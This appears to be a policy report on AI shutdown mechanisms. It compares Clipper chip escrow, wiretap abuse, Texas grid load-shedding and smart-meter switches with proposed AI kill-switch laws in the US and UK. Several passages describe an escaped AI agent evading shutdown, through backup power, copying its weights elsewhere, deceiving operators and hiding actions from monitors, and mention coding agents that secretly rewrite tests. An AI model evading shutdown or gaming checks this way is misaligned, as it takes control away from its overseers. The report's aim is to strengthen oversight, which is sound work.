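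Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, found ways for users to keep the encryption but prevent police from decrypting their messages. The receiving chip could not check whether a LEAF contained the real session key, so it relied on the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 values, so a random LEAF passes about once in 65,536 attempts. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds on a prototype plug-in card, so a user could expect to find one that passed in about 42 minutes. The other person's chip would accept it, but police who decrypted it would find random bits instead of the session key.

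The search took 42 minutes, which was too long for telephone calls but not for email or stored files. With 60 cards working in parallel, it would take less than 45 seconds. Two people who had both modified their software didn't need to search, because the receiving chip could generate and load its own LEAF, so the sender never had to transmit one.

Blaze stated that his methods did not let an attacker read encrypted messages, and that in some sense they made users safer by removing the LEAF as a target. NIST quoted the first point in its reply and added that the designers had known users could defeat the access feature if they took enough trouble.

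A 32-bit checksum would have fixed part of the problem, since the search would then take one card about five years on average. But many existing components would have needed a redesign, and two cooperating users could still have skipped the LEAF. Blaze also considered chips that would destroy themselves after too many invalid LEAFs, but warned that this would make the system more vulnerable to attackers who could feed noise into somebody else's connection. An AI chip that disables itself when it detects tampering could have a similar weakness, since an attacker might trigger the protection on purpose.

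### Do AI kill switches repeat the mistake?

CyberScoop's 2026 opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* opposes the bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. It argues that a kill switch is a back door, a vulnerability built on purpose, and that attackers will look for it and defenders will lose more often than not. It also argues that once banks, power grids and water systems depend on AI agents, a switch would become a point of failure for all of them.

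The article wrongly says that the 1994 flaw in Clipper let unauthorised parties exploit the back door. Blaze showed that the flaw let users avoid the back door. Clipper is therefore poor evidence that attackers will take over a built-in control, and better evidence that the people under a control will find ways around it. That is a serious problem for AI chips whose owners want to run forbidden jobs. The Athens case would have supported the article's argument much better.

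The article concedes that Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service, but it treats the underlying problem as the same. The difference matters more than the article suggests. A wiretap is useless if its target knows about it, so CALEA requires carriers to keep interceptions secret. That secrecy also protects illegal wiretaps. The illegal wiretaps in Athens ran for almost seven months, and might have run much longer if the intruders had not disrupted the delivery of text messages.

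Misuse of an AI shutdown switch is easier to detect and undo than misuse of a wiretap. Users notice within minutes when a service stops, and an alarm can sound every time someone uses the switch. Officials can announce a shutdown order, and companies can invite outsiders to watch a test. A company can also restart a service that an attacker has stopped, but nobody can take back a recording of a minister's call. These advantages apply to a complete and open shutdown. If officials could quietly slow a model down or cut off a single customer, misuse might stay hidden for as long as an illegal wiretap.

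Visibility does little to limit the immediate damage, though. If an attacker stops a hospital's software for an hour, patients may die even if everyone knows what has happened. A single command could also affect millions of people, whereas the Athens intruders tapped about 100 phones. Under CALEA, the Attorney General specifies how many interceptions carriers must be able to run at once, and carriers have little reason to build capacity for many more, which modestly limits the scale. Developers could similarly limit how much any one order can stop.

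How much new access a kill switch creates depends on where it is installed. Clipper would have given the government access to calls that otherwise only the callers could understand. A company that runs a model on its own machines can already turn it off, and an attacker who took over those machines could do the same. A legal duty to keep that ability adds little risk if the company's own staff stay in control of it. The article's argument is much stronger for a remote switch in a customer's computers or chips, which would be a new way in.

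The same distinction applies to the concern raised in the article that foreign governments won't want American agents with a remote kill switch. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models, which didn't require a law mandating such a switch, already gave them reason to worry. Customers that run a model on their own machines have much more to lose from a mandatory switch than customers of a hosted model, who depend on its developer with or without the mandate.

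Audit powers resemble wiretaps more closely than shutdown powers do. Someone who opens a log of conversations with a chatbot can read them without the users ever finding out, and nobody can undo a leak. Clipper's plan to split each key between two agencies resembled the later scheme in which three of five key-holders must agree to open a log. The Salt Typhoon hacks are a further warning that records of whom the authorities are investigating need as much protection as the conversations. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the halt system separate from the logs, so that an intruder who broke into the halt system could stop jobs but not read what anyone had written.

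The wiretap cases offer practical lessons for both kinds of power. A company that isn't ready to audit a control should leave it out or disable it, and Vodafone did neither. A rule that an employee must approve each use works only if the software enforces it. The Athens intruders' program started wiretaps directly, without an employee's approval. People should copy a suspicious AI system's logs and saved state before stopping it, if they have time. If the system is already attacking someone, they should stop it first, even though some evidence may be lost.

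Telephone companies carry out wiretaps regularly, so their staff know the procedure and have a chance to notice faults. An emergency shutdown mechanism for AI might go unused for years, so its operators would need drills to stay as skilled.

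## Disconnection and readiness built into electricity systems

Electricity networks contain emergency controls that may sit idle for years and then have to work within half a second. Household meters contain remote switches, which British suppliers have used on customers in debt. European governments made the builders of new power plants consider leaving room for carbon-capture equipment, and Texas now requires large new data centres to be ready for disconnection in a power shortage. These four designs differ in who decides to use them and how much of each is built before it is needed.

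### Relays that need no decision

The American grid runs at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles of alternating current a second. When customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. If it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which worsens the shortage and can cause the grid to collapse.

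Utilities protect the grid with under-frequency load shedding. A relay measures the grid's frequency and, when it drops to a set value, opens a circuit breaker, cutting off the customers on that circuit. This typically takes half a second, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator and the organisation that sets grid reliability standards. Nobody has to decide anything during the emergency, because the rules already set the frequency that triggers the cut and the share of demand to disconnect.

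Most of Texas has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. In February 2021 it had these settings:

| Frequency | What the relays cut | When power plants could disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| 59.4 Hz | Nothing | After nine minutes |
| 59.3 Hz | At least 5% of demand | After nine minutes |
| 58.9 Hz | At least 15% in total | After nine minutes |
| 58.5 Hz | At least 25% in total | After nine minutes |
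| 58.4 Hz | No further stage | After 30 seconds |

Under these settings, no relay would act if the frequency settled at 59.35 Hz, but power plants could start disconnecting nine minutes later.

### Texas in February 2021

Soon after midnight on 15 February, many power plants across Texas were failing in extreme cold. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand at 1:20 a.m. and then another 1,000, but the frequency kept falling. Operators soon had only nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting. The frequency stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes before their orders brought it back up. *2021 Cold Weather*, a presentation by Coleman, a NERC adviser, gives the lowest point as 59.3 Hz. That was right at the first relay setting, so the automatic system had barely begun to act when the grid was close to collapse.

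ERCOT later closed the gap. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2023) adds an "anti-stall" stage of automatic demand cuts at 59.5 Hz, above the frequency at which the power plants' nine minutes begin. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) replaces the three original stages with five, each cutting another 5% of demand. ERCOT's yearly surveys of whether utilities complied with the relay rules could not have found the gap, because it would have existed even if every relay had been set correctly.

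By 7 p.m. on 15 February, operators had cut 20,000 MW by hand, more than the about 17,500 MW that all three relay stages together would have cut at the previous evening's record demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the cold spell, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC reported at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the outages.

Operators normally rotate such cuts so that each neighbourhood loses power only briefly. In Texas they had to reserve circuits carrying a quarter of demand for the relays and also spare critical customers such as hospitals. If the critical circuits carried 30% of demand, 45% would be left for rotation. At the worst point operators had to cut as much as 28% of demand, so homes on the rotated circuits would have been without power 62% of the time. Operators ended up cutting some of the circuits reserved for the relays, and those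 relays would have had nothing left to disconnect if the frequency had dropped again.

The cuts also reduced the supply of fuel to power plants during a shortage of generation. Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and gas wells and processing plants often need electricity. Utilities had planned to spare critical customers, but most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not registered as critical or otherwise protected, and some lost power in the cuts. Freezing equipment did far more damage overall. Investigators could not say how much the cuts added, partly because so few facilities were registered as critical and partly because the weather was also bringing down power lines.

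This was a known risk. After a cold spell in 2011, a joint federal report had recommended that utilities review which gas facilities were critical. ERCOT cancelled its winter 2020 load-shedding drills because of the pandemic. The drills might have revealed the problem, but only if someone had asked what each circuit supplied.

Anyone preparing to halt a widely used AI model needs a similar list of critical uses. A hospital or pipeline company may depend on the model through another firm's software without the developer knowing. The engineers fixing the problem may also use tools that run on the halted model. Developers could ask business customers to register critical uses in advance, but they would have to check the claims, since every customer has a reason to call its own use critical.

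AI developers will find it harder to copy the relays' automatic trigger. Frequency is a single number that anyone on the grid can measure, and a low value is itself the danger. Developers have no comparable measure of whether an AI system has escaped control. They could automate a halt for a specific event, such as a research model reaching the internet, but a person will probably have to judge most other cases.

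### Remote switches in household meters

A relay cuts off a whole circuit, so people who live near a police station may keep their power while the next street loses it. A smart meter with a remote switch can disconnect one home, which in principle would let operators share out power cuts more fairly.

In *Who controls the off switch?*, a 2010 paper, Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Shailendra Fuloria warned that the switches would also create a new target. Before the switches, an attacker who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations, substations and transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. With the switches in place, an attacker who took over the central system could tell every meter to cut the supply, then change the meters' cryptographic keys so that the company could not turn them back on. Electricians would have to bypass the meters one house at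 a time, and replacing them would take years.

The paper's proposed safeguards resemble those for AI chips. If thieves stole one energy company's key, another company and the regulator could jointly take over the first company's meters. The regulator's equipment could limit such takeovers to a few thousand a day, so that no one could use this emergency route to spread an attack. Before moving a customer to prepayment, the meter would announce the change and wait 14 days. This delay would expose a mass attack through that function before anyone lost power.

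A check on switch-off commands is not enough if other commands have the same effect. An attacker could raise the price of electricity so high that a prepaying customer's credit ran out almost at once. Similarly, a developer that required two signatures to shut a model down would need to protect the setting that limits how often customers can use it, because lowering that limit to one request an hour would have much the same effect. Electricity companies also could not give every household an emergency "on" button, because people could use it to avoid paying.

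Britain's Data Communications Company, which carries messages between suppliers and smart meters, compares the number of sensitive commands each supplier sends with preset limits. If a supplier exceeds a limit, the company holds the extra commands until someone confirms that they are genuine. With a limit of 5,000 disconnections a day, an attacker who controlled a supplier with four million customers would need 800 days to disconnect them all. The limit would also delay a genuine mass disconnection, so emergency staff would need a way to raise it quickly. It offers little protection to any one household, because a single improper command looks like a routine one.

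### Moving indebted households to prepayment

The energy companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who did not pay. With older meters, moving someone to prepayment against their will could require a court warrant and a home visit. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post introducing the paper, reported that British suppliers were demanding a remote switch to avoid the court orders. Anderson and Fuloria noted that in Italy, where the utility ENEL had already installed more than 30 million smart meters, switching customers in arrears to prepayment had become easy and saved a lot of money.

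A prepayment meter cuts off the supply when the credit runs out, so the supplier never has to order a disconnection, but a household that cannot pay still loses power. When energy prices rose sharply in 2022, British suppliers moved many indebted customers to prepayment, switching some meters remotely and fitting others under warrant. The charity Citizens Advice estimated that 600,000 people were forced onto prepayment that year because they could not afford their bills, up from 380,000 in 2021.

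The practice became a scandal in February 2023, when *The Times* reported that contractors for British Gas had broken into vulnerable people's homes to fit the meters. Suppliers stopped moving customers to prepayment against their will while the regulator, Ofgem, wrote stricter rules. Under those rules, suppliers must try at least ten times to contact a customer and must visit the home before forcing a switch to prepayment. They may not force the switch on households that need a continuous supply for health reasons.

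The remote switch had removed a court hearing and a home visit. Somebody might have noticed at either step that a customer was ill, and Ofgem had to put the visit back. The worst reports, however, concerned physical installation, and the switch did not cause the rise in energy prices. The suppliers' commands were genuine, so the volume check would not have helped. If a shutdown power for AI can also be used against individual customers, its designers should probably expect pressure to use it for unpaid bills and contract disputes. They could require separate authority for those uses, or leave the ability to target individual customers out of the emergency system.

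### Power plants with room for carbon capture

A 2009 European Union directive required developers of new combustion plants with a capacity of 300 MW or more to assess whether suitable storage sites for carbon dioxide were available, and whether transporting the gas and adding capture equipment later would be technically and economically feasible. If these conditions were met, the authorities had to make sure that the site kept enough space for the equipment.

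Britain was stricter and refused permission to developers who could not show that retrofitting carbon capture later was feasible. Its 2009 guidance suggested about 3.75 hectares for capture equipment at a 500 MW gas plant. Developers had to keep the land free but did not have to buy the equipment.

No plant built under these rules is known to have added full-scale capture. Two of the best-known retrofits were on much older units that weren't designed for capture. Boundary Dam in Canada added it in 2014 to a unit from around 1970, and Petra Nova in Texas began capturing carbon in 2017 from a unit that opened in 1982. Reserving space was therefore not enough to bring about a retrofit, and it was not always necessary.

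The rule may still have been reasonable. If the land costs £2 million and has a 5% chance of being used, reserving it is worthwhile when it would cut the cost of a retrofit by more than £40 million. But space was probably the easiest requirement to meet. A plant also needed a pipeline, a working storage site, and a carbon price or subsidy high enough to pay for capture, and no developer could supply all of these alone. Environmental campaigners complained that the "capture-ready" label helped companies win approval for plants that would go on emitting for decades.

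These plants did not have a latent option, because their operators had not installed or tested any equipment. They had only made a later retrofit easier. A data centre that leaves a slot for a future monitoring device would be in the same position, and its owner should not describe it as ready for inspection. In February 2026, England replaced its original rule, which provided for only one technology, with a broader one that covers smaller plants and also lets developers prepare for conversion to hydrogen.

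### Data centres that Texas can disconnect

During the 2021 blackouts in Texas, homes lost power while some industrial sites kept it, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires large new customers to take part in emergency power cuts. The law firm Pillsbury says utilities must develop procedures for cutting these customers' demand and install any equipment needed to do so.

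The duty covers customers that connect after 31 December 2025. Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* lists exceptions for critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities, so the law avoids one of the mistakes of 2021. Inside Climate News gives 75 MW as the law's general threshold. But Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* reads the disconnection duty as covering all non-critical customers served at transmission voltage, the high voltage used for long-distance lines, which would include some customers below 75 MW. The law firm Perkins Coie expected the state's utility commission to confirm the 75 MW threshold in its rule on grid connections, due in final form by mid-2026.

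Customers of 75 MW or more can also join a voluntary programme in which they reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when asked, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* says that they must get at least 24 hours' notice. That is enough time to save a training run and move other work elsewhere, but too long to wait if an AI system is attacking someone.

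Senate Bill 6 is the closest of the four designs to a pause mechanism for AI because the equipment has to be in place beforehand, the customer works normally until an emergency, and the power comes back afterwards. Like other duties that start with new equipment, it has the weakness of leaving out existing facilities, in this case data centres connected before 2026.

The 75 MW threshold is also high. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kW including cooling and supporting equipment, so 75 MW can run about 50,000 of them. A dangerous agent on 1,000 chips would need less than 2 MW. The law would apply to it only if it ran inside a much larger site, and cutting the power would then also affect the site's other users.

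### Off the grid and still running

When electricity is short, a data centre that switches to its own generators helps the grid as much as one that shuts down. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires large customers to disclose substantial backup generation. When the grid operator orders them to use it in an emergency, that use must count as a cut in demand in the market, according to COMPASS (2025), a policy summary from the University of Texas.

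Federal officials have taken the same approach. In July 2026 the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave, which left more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An order in October allowed a power distributor to tell large customers to switch to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Data centres could keep all their computers running under either order.

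Data centres are built to switch to their own power automatically. When a fault hit a high-voltage line in northern Virginia in July 2024, about 60 data centres did so almost at once, taking roughly 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. Batteries typically carry the load for the first few minutes, until diesel generators take over. A 100 MW site running on generators burns about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, more than 20 tanker loads. Officials could therefore eventually stop a large site by blocking fuel deliveries, but many sites store enough fuel for a day or more.

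An agent would need much less time than that to copy itself elsewhere. If a model's weights take up a terabyte, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about 13 minutes. The agent would still need suitable computers to run on at the other end.

### The Brown University study of cutting power

The Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues ranks six responses to an escaped AI system, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

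| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
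| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the site's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues base their case on a moderately capable agent running on identifiable machines, rather than on a threat to civilisation, in which officials might simply ignore the law. In their scenario, an agent built for commercial cyber operations breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials through its deployer's verified billing account and extracts payments described as consulting fees. This is serious enough to justify cutting the power, but probably not serious enough for a utility's lawyers to disregard the risk of lawsuits.

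Cutting power becomes relevant only after the earlier steps have failed. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the system may have turned the company's monitoring and credentials against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures are not independent, since a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. Multiplying four small probabilities together would therefore understate the chance that the last step will be needed.

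The paper's five failure modes for a power cut-off include difficulty finding the machines, the backup power that kept data centres running in two recent grid disconnections, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The machines can be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so it can be done at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the well-known training centres.

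The main problem is legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). American electricity law is not designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial building because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Authority is also divided between states, which generally regulate service to customers, and federal agencies, which oversee the interstate grid. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but Heatmap notes that an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere first. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

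They conclude that the courts are the realistic route if private companies won't act, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop. This seems right, and it suggests officials should put more effort into the fourth step. A court order to the data centre's operator can cover the generators as well as the grid supply, and the operator's staff know which machines to turn off. An order would not be instant, but courts could save hours by keeping a judge on call and agreeing in advance on what evidence an application needs.

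### Giving a grid switch a second purpose

Equipment installed under Senate Bill 6 could physically disconnect a data centre for any reason. But the law provides for using it in an electricity shortage, and a utility that used it against a suspected rogue AI when there was no shortage might have to defend itself in court.

*The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers over electricity designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A determined administration might read the same kind of power broadly enough to disconnect a data centre. But such improvised authority is least useful when a halt is urgent, because a utility would have to obey a doubtful order within minutes. When the order is to keep a plant open for months, there is time to argue in court.

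A clear law would have to specify what kind of AI incident justifies a disconnection, who decides, how long the order lasts and how the owner can challenge it. Utilities can't judge whether an AI system is dangerous, so the decision should come from someone who can. Utilities would need a way to check that an order is genuine, and protection from liability when they obey a valid one.

The switch would also have to stop the backup supply. Many server rooms already have an emergency power-off button that disconnects the batteries as well as the mains, so that firefighters can work safely. Connecting that button to a remote command would be fairly simple, but it would create the sort of target that Anderson and Fuloria warned about. It would be safer to require staff on site to press the button when they receive a valid order, and to test this in a part of the building with no live customers.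 This would fail if the staff were unreachable or unwilling, so officials would also need the legal right to enter and press the button themselves.

Grid operators would have to take part as well. In the Virginia incident, the sudden loss of so much demand pushed up the frequency and voltage, and operators had to adjust their equipment. Disconnecting several of the largest AI sites at once could endanger the grid, so an order might have to stagger the cuts. Officials would also need an up-to-date record, compiled before any emergency, of which sites run powerful models and which critical services share their buildings. Texas utilities lacked a similar list of gas facilities when the 2021 emergency began.

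## Laws that require a shutdown ability and powers to order its use

American electricity law gives officials no clear way to disconnect a dangerous AI system. In 2026 legislators in Washington and London proposed shutdown laws specifically for AI, and California began to consider one. The proposals differ in who must build the mechanism, who may order its use, what evidence an order requires and how a company can appeal.

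Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

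### What companies would have to build

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA. Within 90 days of the law's passage, the Secretary would have to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
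- shut the system down

The list doesn't mention training, so a company could probably comply without being able to halt a training run. The third item is also broader than an emergency power needs to be, because the risks it covers include a violation of any law or of the company's own terms of service. A company would therefore need a way to cut off individual customers whom the government names. Such an ability can spread to ordinary disputes, as when British energy suppliers used remote meter switches against indebted households.

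When writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework of "deployment corrections", a term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023, but would not have to include it. The framework could include slowing the model's output, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

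The bill doesn't require companies to test the mechanism, so a company could comply by installing a switch that it never tries and that might not work. The Secretary could probably fix this by defining "technical capability" in the rule as a capability the company has demonstrated. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, but it would have 180 days to do so, and the standards could arrive three months after the binding rule.

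### Which companies and which incidents

A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that build the model into their own systems count too, so a cloud provider that resells another developer's model could be covered if it earns enough. A developer that only publishes weights probably isn't covered, and it couldn't recall the weights once they were published.

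Both thresholds have odd effects. A model that took $150 million of computing would no longer be covered if cloud prices halved, although it would be no less dangerous. If "technology" means a single model, a new model would not be covered at first because it earned nothing in the year before its release. Fable 5, for example, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had no revenue in 2025. Regulators could close this gap by treating all of a company's models as one technology. The Secretary would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and the department could use those updates to correct both problems.

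The government could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means any of these:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
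- the system gets out of control, for example by pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

The second kind of incident has a high threshold, but the last has almost none. Under a literal reading of the definition, a coding agent that secretly rewrites a test so that its program passes is pursuing an unintended goal, and may also be hiding an action. AI agents cheat this way fairly often, so the Secretary might be able to find a covered incident at almost any large developer at any time. The main limit on the power would then be the requirement that an order be "proportionate".

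### From an order to an appeal

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that an incident had occurred, and could then order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the measurements recorded while it ran), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to check the company's compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and report the incident to Congress.

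The requirement to preserve the weights and telemetry is one of the better provisions in the bill. Vodafone Greece lost much of the evidence of the wiretaps on its network after they were discovered, partly because nobody had a duty to stop routine deletion.

Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking doesn't suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is refused if the Secretary doesn't respond. The company may wait until the following Monday for an answer, with its model switched off the whole time. It also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review it. The bill doesn't specify whether the court may suspend the order in the meantime.

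This is still far more process than Anthropic got with Lutnick's letter in June. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it. An order that lapsed after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence would be much closer to a pause.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be roughly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earned $50 billion. The biggest developers might find it cheaper to pay than to stop, especially since the Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law, which would probably worry them more. Companies would owe nothing for minor or technical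 violations that they correct within 30 days of discovering them.

### Would the bill have covered the incidents behind it?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June. The bill probably wouldn't have applied to either.

Covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exemption ended when the agents left that environment.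 This seems the better reading, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The Secretary couldn't settle the question through the annual updates, because they don't cover the definition of an incident.

The exemption is useful because companies would otherwise have a reason to test less. Without it, a company whose model resisted shutdown in a test might have to report an incident and risk an order. Congress could keep this protection and still cover escapes by ending the exemption whenever a model affects a computer outside the test.

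Unreleased models are the harder problem because the bill would not require a company to be able to shut down a model it uses only internally. A company can keep its most capable model for internal use indefinitely. The research model that contacted an outside chatbot in September was still in training and had no customers.

The Fable 5 case falls outside the bill for a different reason. Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards, but it didn't escape anyone's control or cause mass harm, and a failed safeguard alone isn't a covered incident. Commerce would also have kept its export powers, because the bill doesn't limit them. If Congress wants the new procedure to replace improvised orders like the one in June, it will have to add a clause saying so.

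The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he could reintroduce it with better prospects, because Democrats will hold the House majority from January and his fellow Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House.

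### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier asked who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when. They cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused, so politicians have reason to act before they have good answers to these questions. The table compares the answers in the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who must build | Who may order | On what evidence | Appeal |
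|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Companies above both thresholds | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | To the Secretary, and to a federal appeals court |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of the largest models; operators of large computing clusters | No official; a court could grant an injunction | A breach of the law | Ordinary court appeals |
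| California's executive order (September 2026) | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| UK, Sobel's amendment | Data centre operators | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a security failure that poses a catastrophic risk | High Court, against enforcement action |
| UK, Clement-Jones's amendment | Data centre operators and AI providers | Secretary of State | The same | The same |
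| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Nobody | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | EU courts |

The AI Kill Switch Act is clear about who decides on a shutdown and fairly clear about what must be shut down. It is least clear about when a shutdown is justified, because "loss of control" could mean anything from a coding agent cheating to an AI escaping worldwide.

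### California, from veto to expert panel

Two years before Lieu's bill, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and of any copies and adapted versions it controlled, but not of copies in other people's hands. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model.

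The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it would not have let any official order a shutdown directly. The state's Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked a court for an injunction. Developers would also have had to write down in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models rather than to its shutdown requirement. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but leaves out the shutdown requirement.

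Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order doesn't require a shutoff yet, but asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists the four advisers he named five days later: former White House digital chief Jason Goldman and three professors who work on technology governance, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They will also consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies to check safety claims.

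The two ideas could complement each other, because an inspector inside a company could watch the company test its switch. But the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reports. That ban would probably cover inspectors inside companies, while a shutdown duty fits less clearly into any of the three categories. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further.

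### Britain's last-resort powers

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors, including two Conservatives, tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament (UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, 2026). The amendment would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the plan (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*).

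The bill reached the House of Lords without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones, joined by Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, then proposed a wider version. His text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. Failing to meet the requirements could lead to up to two years in prison.

Both versions are better designed than the American bill in that regulations would have to require secure channels for receiving an order, regular emergency exercises, and a review of the incident before operations resume. Exercises are the best available evidence that an unused switch works, and the review gives the company a known route to restarting.

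The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that a security or operational failure had affected an important computer network, that an AI system had helped to cause it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. These conditions exclude the cheating coding agent that could trigger the American bill. They also exclude a model that has escaped but not yet damaged anything important. For such a case, Clement-Jones proposed a separate clause that would let Britain's AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems and suspend those that fail to meet them. The institute could act before an attack if a system's capabilities alone posed a material risk to essential services.

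In Sobel's text, the right to go to the High Court applies to the enforcement powers, which let officials close premises or turn off systems when they suspect an offence, but not to the original shutdown direction. Computer Weekly describes the right more broadly, as a way for data centres to challenge a shutdown. A company could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review of the direction. The Lords version also added a paragraph on punishments without renumbering the references that follow, so the notice and appeal provisions, as printed, point to the wrong paragraphs. Drafters could easily correct this and should do so before an emergency.

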